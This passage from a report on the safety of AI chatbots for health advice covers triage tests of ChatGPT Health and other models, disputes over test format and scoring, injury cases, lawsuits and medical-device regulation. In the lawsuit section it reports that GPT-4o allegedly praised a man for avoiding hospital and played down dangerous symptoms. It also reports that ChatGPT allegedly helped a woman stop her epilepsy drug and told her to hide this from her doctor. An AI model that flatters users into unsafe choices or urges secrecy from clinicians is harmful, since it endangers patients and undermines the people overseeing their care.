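| Active suicidal thoughts, without a method | 3 | 23 of 96 |
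| A passive wish to be dead | 1 | 2 of 32 |

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts show that the alerts were inconsistent, but are weak evidence that they were inverted. All 16 banners in the first row came from one scenario and all 23 in the second row from another, so a different choice of scenarios could easily have reversed the order. The banner was also rarest for the least severe group. In their reply to the referees, the researchers reported no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity.

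Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that users can't learn when to rely on a safety alert that appears unpredictably. But the researchers counted only the banner, so their figures don't measure how often the written answer directed people to crisis help. For the patient with the blood tests, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours whether or not the banner appeared, a level of urgency the physicians had accepted.

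### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. The company told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and kept updating the model. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), OpenAI also argued that follow-up questions in a real conversation can change the assessment of risk, and noted that ChatGPT Health still had a waitlist. The point about limited access no longer applied after the July release.

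The objection about conversations has merit. The researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Few real users would write that. The researchers included these instructions so that they could count the answers without interpreting them.

The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health acknowledged that OpenAI designed it for longer conversations, but noted that their vignettes were clear and well organised, Digital Health Insights reported. In the study, they argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that patients write. The Oxford trial partly supports this argument, but Google's SymptomAI study suggested that a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of the missing details. A test with a single message can't show which effect is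 larger.

### The Macquarie replication

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much the format mattered, and their results conflict. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through an interface for programmers, but not ChatGPT Health, because it wasn't available in Australia.

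For the first study, the researchers used LLMs to draft 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered them both under Mount Sinai's rules and as ordinary patient messages with no rules about the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without. The researchers then varied only the form of the answer in their asthma scenario, running each model 25 times with each form.

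| Model | Recommended emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

On the same case, three models were correct between 0% and 24% of the time when they had to choose a lettered option, and 100% of the time when they answered in their own words. The correct answer was emergency care, but they usually chose the letter for a less urgent option. An earlier version of the paper contained only this study, and its title attributed the errors to the format rather than the models.

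The second study used the 60 original vignettes in the version without remarks from friends or obstacles to care. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. For two of the formats, an LLM rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a second physician checked the results.

| Message | Form of answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
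|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with Mount Sinai's rules | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, without the rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did slightly worse when they answered patients' messages in free text than when they were given Mount Sinai's exact prompt, but much worse on the emergencies. The last column uses the same four vignettes as Mount Sinai's headline figure, so it is just as weak a guide to other emergencies.

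Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute the difference between their studies partly to the cases used. In the first study, for example, the patient with ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, which makes the emergency hard to miss. That study's main comparison also changed several things at once, including the models' background instructions, whereas the second study separated them.

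The third reason, which the researchers consider the most important, is scoring. When the models had to answer with a letter, the researchers could read it directly, but two LLM judges had to convert each free-text answer into a letter. When a patient described only the symptoms of ketoacidosis, the typical free-text answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", and the researchers had told the judges to ignore contingency plans, so the judges scored many of these answers as C, the level for 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, the answer was the emergency department in all 12 runs.

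Such a plan may be good advice. Someone with known type 1 diabetes usually has a glucose meter, and a nurse on the telephone might well ask for a reading first. But the plan works only if the user takes the reading and acts on it, and many people in the Oxford trial didn't act on good advice they had received. About 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient, but neither team's test let the patient reply.

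Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They also concede that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how they scored it, because each format produced a new answer. The Mount Sinai researchers don't appear to have published a reply, but during peer review they had already accepted that a single-letter answer might not capture the hedged advice ChatGPT Health would give in an open conversation.

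### Model, format or scoring?

On the asthma vignette with measurements, the six models in the Macquarie study were given Mount Sinai's exact prompt and sent the patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 variants, and its errors included the plain variant, the only one the Macquarie team used. The forced letter can't explain that gap, because the format was the same in both tests. ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may be why it did worse. On the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, the six models were right in every run and every format, whereas ChatGPT Health was wrong in 5 of 16 variants.

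Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a more lenient comparison, using the plain variants of the four emergency vignettes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of these four (25%). This figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because in the asthma vignette without measurements, the plain variant happened to be the only one of the 16 for which it recommended the emergency department.

That vignette is the hardest to judge. The six models mostly under-triaged it in every format, choosing the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs even with the original prompt. Either the models share a weakness or the right answer is less certain than the scoring implies. The three Mount Sinai physicians, citing guidelines, thought the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, but the physician who audited answers for the Macquarie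 team disagreed.

In the other version, the raised carbon dioxide makes the danger much clearer, but measuring it takes a blood test that a person wheezing at home is unlikely to have had. ChatGPT Health's clearest asthma failure was therefore in response to an unusual message, and doctors disagree about the more realistic one. Advice to wait a day or two is still worse than the advice to be seen within hours, which the newer models gave when they could answer freely.

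All three explanations are therefore partly right. The product tested in January handled some clear emergencies worse than other models did under the same rules. Format and scoring account for much of the newer models' apparent failure on ketoacidosis. Format is a weaker explanation for the crisis banner's problems, because OpenAI's platform displays the banner separately from the letter the model chooses. The unnatural layout of the messages may still have affected it.

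### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of emergencies that don't depend on blood results. Its 112 vignettes covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders, confusion and other problems, each at four levels of urgency. The researchers tested models from eight companies, including the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and gave each model one long message containing all the relevant facts.

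The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes independently. For vignettes that at least three-quarters of raters called an emergency, the models under-triaged 35 of 430 trials (8.1%).

The 95% interval for the first figure runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. It would have been about 3% to 8% if the 415 trials had been independent, but they came from 15 models answering the same 28 emergency vignettes, and Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for this. Mount Sinai's emergency figure comes from only two scenarios.

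The missed cases resemble Mount Sinai's asthma case. The models often recognised severe deterioration but justified a delay on the grounds that there was no obvious sign, such as active suicidal intent or violence. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 misses, so it was no help in spotting the errors. In the Mount Sinai test, too, confidence didn't predict whether an answer to a given vignette was right.

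By contrast, 763 of the 786 wrong answers on psychiatric cases were too urgent. The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% of them right, whereas ChatGPT Health did best on the intermediate levels in the Mount Sinai test. Chatbots evidently do not all share the same pattern of triage errors.

Format also mattered less in this study. When the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the models missed 3.8% of emergencies instead of 5.5%. The researchers still asked for the timing of any assessment, which may have discouraged the conditional plans that the Macquarie judges found hard to score.

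These results are fairly encouraging for people who describe a crisis fully. However, an LLM wrote the messages to include everything needed for the decision, and their median length was 564 words, while a frightened person may write one line. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the safety features of consumer products, such as crisis banners. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

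### Later tests and the cost of caution

Other tests confirm that results vary by product and model. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of OpenEvidence, the product for clinicians, on the Mount Sinai vignettes. In that test, 12.5% of its answers to emergency cases were under-triaged, all in the versions without measurements. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares newer general-purpose models on questions about breathing problems. Of each model's 50 answers to high-risk questions, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 were under-triaged.

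*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM on 10,030 cases from real hospital records, which can be less tidy than invented ones, and compared its ratings with the five-level scale that American emergency departments use. The LLM under-triaged 13.1% of all patients and 67.1% of those in the most severe group. Nearly all the errors in that group were by one level, which still gives a patient high priority. All the patients had already reached the hospital, so the result doesn't show how many the LLM would have advised to stay at home.

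Thomas Schenk, a doctor and the chief medical officer of the care management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that models should "err on the side of caution". How far they should do so depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency, *m* the harm of missing one and *f* the harm of a false alarm. Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when

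*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a chatbot should send everyone whose risk is above 5% to emergency care. Two chatbots that estimate the same risk for a patient can still give different advice if their thresholds differ. Weilnhammer and colleagues found signs of this in the models they tested, which ranked cases by urgency in similar ways but had different thresholds. The models that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms.

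Ordinary chatbots don't let anyone directly set the threshold for calling a case an emergency. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. The best got only 72.1% of invented cases right, so Bontrup advises against replacing existing triage software with them. But with a 5% margin of error, the models could determine early in an assessment whether about half of users had an emergency, and the rest would answer more questions.

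OpenAI says ChatGPT asks more questions in real conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this by writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a chatbot can ask for a glucose reading and receive one before it gives its final advice. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's claim that its latest models recognise more than 99% of emergencies comes from its own tests. Outside researchers could check that claim on the July release by using similar scripted conversations.

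## How much harm has been recorded

Researchers invented the patients in the triage tests, so nobody was harmed when ChatGPT Health advised someone with worsening asthma to wait a day or two. Most published evidence of bad advice also comes from test questions, which reveal serious errors without harming patients. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots recommended that infants drink water and left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes another in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, although Paxlovid can raise verapamil to dangerous levels.

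An error becomes an injury only if somebody believes the answer and acts on it before anyone steps in. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines part of this process in African primary care, where an LLM advised clinicians. Evaluators judged that 115 of nearly 1,470 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, with major safety concerns in 37. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. They therefore appeared to adopt at least some potentially harmful advice from about 4.6% of all responses. This is a true rate because the total number of responses is known, but it measures risky decisions by trained staff, not injuries, and is of little use for estimating the risk to patients alone at home.

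### Bromide instead of salt

*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* reported the best-known injury in August 2025. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. For three months he had been eating sodium bromide that he bought online, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He had read about the dangers of too much table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted a substitute. Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the nervous system. His bromide level reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the healthy range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

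The blood test leaves little doubt about what made him ill, but what ChatGPT wrote is much less certain. The case report, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, says the switch happened "after consultation with ChatGPT". The doctors had only the man's own account, which he gave once they had his psychosis under control. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* explains that they never saw his chat logs and could only guess that he used version 3.5 or 4.0.

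When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, but it is dangerous in food. Without the man's chat logs, nobody can tell whether he asked a chemistry question and applied the answer to his diet, or whether ChatGPT recommended bromide as a seasoning.

### Three lawsuits

In 2026 at least three lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing physical harm through ChatGPT's medical advice. Another suit, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), concerns a psychiatric crisis. Plaintiffs can quote their conversations with the chatbot, so court filings can be better evidence of what it wrote than the bromide report is. But each complaint gives only one side's argument, which makes the filings weaker evidence of what caused the injury.

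Sam Nelson, aged 19, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents allege that he was asking ChatGPT how to combine drugs, and that it encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They attribute his death to those two drugs and alcohol, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The inference is that he would not have taken the combination without ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

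Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* described his case as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, though Nelson's parents had made a similar claim two months earlier. His lawyers quote his chats with GPT-4o at length in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). He began having dizzy spells in June 2025, and one forced him to stop mid-sermon. Paramedics examined him and thought he was stable. He then spent weeks mostly in a recliner, asking the chatbot for advice.

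GPT-4o attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure. When Winters wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before his collapse on 13 July, it said the tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". He had massive blood clots in both lungs. The lawyers selected these passages from several hundred messages and acknowledge that GPT-4o once mentioned seeing a neurologist, but the quotations are strong evidence that it reassured him when it should have told him to see a doctor.

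The cause of the clots is harder to establish. According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the clots formed because he moved too little, but also thought that smaller clots had possibly caused his earlier dizziness. If so, some clots may have been there before GPT-4o encouraged him to stay in the recliner, and its first mistake was to miss them, as the paramedics may also have done. Both could be true, since weeks of sitting could have made an existing problem much worse. But he was also sitting because he was dizzy, so nobody knows how much he would have moved without the advice.

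The most recent case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy. She sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Her parents sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported. She cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to nothing. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures, according to the Israeli news report *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026).

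Wan died of what doctors call sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy a year. Stopping the drug is a plausible cause, because uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. But people who take their medication also die this way, so her death can't prove that she would have lived if she had stayed on the drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court has tested the claim. OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

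### Cases of benefit

The stories of people whom ChatGPT helped have similar gaps. In Ayrin Santoso's story, which OpenAI published, ChatGPT gave a warning about her mother's loss of vision. The inference is that her mother would have reached hospital too late without it. That may be right, but a web search for "sudden loss of vision" might have sent her there just as fast.

In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother entered the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. This is a stronger case than Santoso's because of that confirmation, but it is unknown how long the family would have waited for a doctor to make the diagnosis without ChatGPT.

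Nobody can calculate a rate from either group of stories. A harmful case tends to become public when the injury is severe, the chats survive and a lawyer takes the case. The same two legal organisations, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, represent both Winters and Nelson's parents. A beneficial case becomes public when a company or a journalist likes the story. Someone who spent an extra week in pain, or saw a doctor a week earlier, because of a chatbot will usually appear in neither group. Dividing the known cases by the number of users would understate both how often ChatGPT harms people and how often it helps them.

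All these cases involve ChatGPT, but it is also by far the most popular chatbot for health questions, so this is not evidence that Claude or Gemini is safer.

### Why the counts are missing

Hospitals learn about many accidents because staff fill in incident reports. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home has no such form to fill in, and may not know that the advice was bad. If the patient dies, the death certificate will list a cause such as an overdose or epilepsy, not the chatbot's advice.

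American medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This reporting system doesn't cover ChatGPT, because a general-purpose chatbot is not a registered device.

Medical records could fill part of the gap if clinicians wrote down where patients got their ideas. Winters told his doctors that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers, according to his complaint, yet one of them described his dysautonomia as "self-diagnosed from the internet". His occupational therapists did name ChatGPT, so a search of hospital records for that word would find their note but miss the doctor's. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients about prescribing advice from AI. If clinicians also recorded the answers, researchers could count them.

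Hospitals have trouble recognizing and reporting harm even when it happens on site. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks "Lack of Recognition and Reporting of Harm Events" fifth among the year's patient safety concerns.

### ECRI's new reporting pathway

In August 2026 ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. It asked for reports of suspected errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI tools, including mistakes that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI handles these reports the same way it handles reports about devices, and tells the sender what it found.

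ECRI asked healthcare providers, health systems and clinicians to report AI problems. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) adds risk managers to the list. Neither mentions patients, although ECRI has invited them to report device problems in the past, according to APSF's *The Role of ECRI in Medical Device Incidents*. The new pathway is for problems "encountered in clinical or operational use", which fits a nurse asking a chatbot about a pump much better than a patient asking about salt.

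The network would therefore probably receive a report about a patient's own use of a chatbot only if the patient saw a clinician and mentioned the chatbot, and the clinician suspected a connection and decided that it belonged in a report about "clinical AI". The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning might have filed such a report. Even then, ECRI would have had little to investigate, because it can't examine an unsaved conversation with a retired model the way it can examine a broken defibrillator in its laboratory.

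ECRI also published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. The last figure may be the most informative, because people whose job is to find errors often couldn't tell whether there had been any. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Each respondent may oversee thousands of patients, so this isn't an error rate per patient or per answer. The tool respondents encountered most often was the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes.

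### Would anyone notice 300 injuries a week?

By OpenAI's count, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If the answers seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 300 people a week, or about 15,600 a year. This rate is made up to illustrate how much harm could go undetected, and is not an estimate of actual harm.

If a fifth of those people lived in the United States, its roughly 6,000 hospitals would receive 60 of them a week, so an average hospital would see one about every two years. One might arrive with a seizure and the next with an overdose, and each would have an ordinary explanation. Bromide poisoning attracted attention partly because doctors hardly ever see it now, whereas a person who has a stroke after stopping a blood pressure drug on a chatbot's advice looks like any other stroke patient.

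Benefits would be just as hard to detect. If ChatGPT led another 300 people a week to go to hospital in time, their records would show their arrival but not ChatGPT's role in it.

### What a usable measurement would need

Measuring the risk first requires a denominator, the number of people exposed to it. The 300 million figure is a poor denominator because it includes people asking about insurance bills. To judge the danger of advice like Wan's, researchers would need to know how many people with epilepsy ask a chatbot about reducing their medication. OpenAI could estimate this from its logs, but outsiders can't.

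Measuring the harm would also require a comparison group, because some users would fall ill or die anyway. About 0.6% of the world's population has epilepsy. If the same is true of ChatGPT's weekly health users, 1.8 million of them have it. At one sudden death per 1,000 a year, about 35 of them would die suddenly every week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have discussed their medication with it shortly before. Even an alarming list of such deaths would be little evidence of harm until someone compared the death rate with that of similar patients who hadn't used a chatbot.

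Finally, researchers would have to link the conversations to later outcomes, such as hospital admissions and deaths. Since July, OpenAI has been able to do some of this for American users who connect their medical records, if they consent. But these volunteers may be more careful or more ill than average.

A randomised trial could measure common effects, such as whether people see a doctor sooner. It would be impractical for harm as rare as one injury per million users a week, because researchers would have to follow a million chatbot users for three weeks to expect even three injuries. It makes more sense to start with the injured. Researchers could compare patients admitted with seizures after cutting their medication with similar patients who had no such crisis, and see how many in each group had asked a chatbot about cutting medication. This would show whether chatbot advice was more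 common among the injured, but calculating injuries per million users would still require knowing the number of users. Saved chats would be much more reliable than memory for this comparison, since people who have been hurt tend to search their memories harder for a cause.

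## Who should prevent the harm

ECRI uses "misuse" to mean relying on a tool for a job that nobody designed or tested it for. Someone who measures a baby's medicine with a kitchen spoon is misusing the spoon, even if it is well made. ECRI therefore directs its advice mainly to people who use chatbots and to the hospitals that employ some of those users.

The developers' own terms support ECRI in calling the use of chatbots for diagnosis "misuse". ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use ChatGPT for medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

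The objection is that the same companies invite health questions. OpenAI announces how many people ask ChatGPT about health, tests its models on medical conversations, and since July has let ordinary chats draw on medical records. A company that builds features for a use should expect that use. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, already requires manufacturers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". On this view, a maker who knows that people will use a product wrongly has to design for that, whatever the terms of service say.

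The students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile make the legal version of this argument in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). They also write that users are "misusing" ChatGPT Health when they seek medical advice from it, but they still blame OpenAI because they see the lack of guardrails against this as an intentional feature of the product.

"Misuse" is a fair word for a nurse asking a general-purpose chatbot where to put an electrode, since the proper source is the manufacturer's instructions, but not for a patient who connects her records and asks ChatGPT to explain a blood test, as OpenAI suggests she do. ECRI chose the word in January, when ChatGPT Health was still separate from ordinary ChatGPT, and it has become less apt since the two merged.

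### Checking and disclaimers

ECRI advises patients, clinicians and other users to learn the limits of chatbots and always verify their answers with a knowledgeable source. This is good advice for people who have such a source, but many people ask a chatbot because they can't reach a doctor, so they can't ask one to check the answer either. Verifying every answer is also too much to ask, because someone who has to call a nurse each time gains little by asking the chatbot first.

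Christie Bergerson of ECRI advised people to check a chatbot's answers before acting on them. This is more practical than checking every answer, since people act on far fewer answers than they read. The checks matter most before someone changes a medicine or decides not to seek care, the two decisions at issue in the lawsuits over Bowen Wan and Scott Winters.

Few people seem to check a chatbot's answers, judging by Yun and Bickmore's small survey. Checking can also fail. In Chanda's experiment, misleading citations persuaded some physicians. A chatbot's own citations are a weak check because the system that made the mistake also selected the evidence for it. A better check is to ask a pharmacist or use a health service's website found without the chatbot.

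Disclaimers are supposed to prompt people to check a chatbot's answers, but models have largely stopped including them. In 2025, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou compared models from successive years and found that 26.3% of LLM answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. They looked for disclaimers in the answers themselves, so a standing notice beneath the chat window wouldn't count.

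This decline may matter less than it seems. If every answer ends with "I am not a doctor", the disclaimer doesn't show which answers are dangerous, and regular users learn to skip it. A warning tied to the user's own symptoms is more useful, but the model has to detect the danger and keep giving the warning. According to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician, then dropped that advice and played down his symptoms as he kept asking for weeks.

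### Committees, training and audits

ECRI recommends that health systems set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and regularly audit how AI tools perform. A governance committee typically decides which tools staff may use and for what purpose, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Marcus Schabacker described some of this work to buyers of AI devices in November, Health Data Management reported. He said a committee should first ask whether a product solves a problem that staff have. It should also find out which patients the developer's data came from, because a tool can work less well on people who differ from them. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose this in a format similar to a nutrition label. He also advised hospitals to ask who else uses the product and to seek an independent assessment where possible.

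Schabacker also asked who has the authority to intervene. One person may need to override a single answer, another to suspend the tool across a unit, and a third to decide that it is safe to turn back on. If a hospital doesn't assign this authority, a nurse who notices a bad answer may ignore it and leave the next nurse to find it. Schabacker was sceptical of human review that is only a formality, such as a clinician's quick glance at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. A hospital has to know what the reviewer is checking for and how often they catch a serious error.

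Training can address automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), distinguishes two mistakes this bias causes. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system didn't prompt it. Training that only tells people to scrutinise answers addresses just the first mistake, because a doctor can check every sentence of a chatbot's reply and still miss a test it didn't mention. Faruq and Deoras add that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, which is common on a busy ward.

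An audit at the University of Michigan shows what checking can reveal, although it concerned a prediction tool rather than a chatbot. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues compared sepsis warnings from a widely used program by Epic, a maker of hospital record software, with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. The researchers could calculate this because the hospital had recorded both the program's scores and the patients' outcomes.

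When a nurse uses a chatbot on their own phone, the hospital has no record of the conversation. Even when a hospital supplies the chatbot and keeps the conversations, a small audit can be falsely reassuring. Suppose one answer in 200 is harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 random answers has about a 61% chance of finding no harmful ones, and would have to read about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing answers to the riskiest questions, such as those about doses, would be more efficient but wouldn't measure the overall error rate.

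Some hospitals are much better placed to vet AI tools than others. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that her university's medical centre and its peers scrutinise these tools closely. She thinks hospitals should vet tools and use them responsibly, but that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience is "not always happening". Provider groups went further in October, lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices and arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in shifting liability away from their members, but they are right that a small rural hospital can't test a language model as thoroughly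 as its developer can.

A hospital's committee governs the tools the hospital buys, but ECRI's top hazard mostly involves tools outside the committee's control. A hospital can still offer staff an approved alternative and list the questions they must not settle with a chatbot. It can also keep manufacturers' instructions within easy reach, which might do more to prevent a burn from a misplaced electrode than teaching staff how LLMs work. These measures don't help patients who use chatbots at home.

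### Changing the chatbot

ECRI's brief contains a strong argument for putting more of the work on developers. ECRI writes that an engineering solution that eliminates a hazard "will always be preferable" to training that can only warn of it. Its fifth hazard, for example, is misconnected tubing, which can happen because the same type of connector fits different lines. ECRI recommends connectors that fit only the matching line, so that even an exhausted nurse can't join the wrong two. But its public advice on chatbots consists almost entirely of caution, training, verification and oversight by hospitals.

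ECRI's audience partly explains this, since most of its readers run hospitals and can't redesign ChatGPT. ECRI also says its members' edition includes steps for industry, some of which may concern chatbots. The comparison with connectors is also limited, because a connector can make one particular mistake physically impossible, while no known change to an LLM blocks all the wrong answers and lets the right ones through. Design changes can reduce the hazard but not eliminate it, so users and hospitals would still need to be careful.

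One promising change is to have the chatbot ask for missing facts before it gives advice, as the more accurate versions of Google's SymptomAI did. This takes time, and someone who wants to know whether ibuprofen can be taken with food won't answer ten questions first, so the chatbot has to determine when the extra questions are worthwhile.

A chatbot could show uncertainty by naming the fact that would change its advice. This may work better than stating how confident it is, which did not help in spotting errors in the triage tests. For example, a chatbot that suspects a migraine could add that a headache that came on within seconds needs an ambulance. The user would only have to remember how the headache began, rather than interpret a percentage.

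A chatbot can also escalate urgent cases by telling users to go to hospital and, where the company has clinicians, offering to connect them with one. More cautious advice will produce more false alarms, as the triage tests showed. Developers could at least give the chatbot some memory of earlier conversations. If a user ignores advice to see a doctor and returns with worsening symptoms, the chatbot should repeat the advice more firmly.

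Developers could also make their chatbots refuse a few dangerous requests. ChatGPT might refuse, for instance, to draw up a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug. But a person who has already decided to stop may then do so all at once, which can be more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually. The chatbot would therefore also have to explain the danger of stopping suddenly and urge the person to call the prescriber or a pharmacist before changing anything.

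### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The law covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other medical purposes. An ordinary camera, for example, could become a medical device if its maker sold it for detecting skin cancer.

A company can't avoid the law just by denying that its product has a medical purpose. Martin and Peile explain that the FDA may infer the purpose from other evidence, including how the product works, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its actual use. They argue that OpenAI knows people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid seeing a doctor and has done too little to stop them. Knowledge alone shouldn't be enough to establish a medical purpose, because Google also knows that people diagnose themselves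 with its search engine. The case against OpenAI is stronger because it also rests on design and marketing.

Software that helps clinicians make decisions has had a special exemption since 2016, when Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. A program is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
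- It offers recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for them, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software for patients can't meet the third condition. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Treating it differently from software for clinicians makes sense if clinicians can spot a bad recommendation and patients usually can't. Chanda's experiment suggests that this assumption is only partly true.

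The FDA's examples show how much depends on the user and the urgency.

| What the software does | Who uses it | How the FDA treats it |
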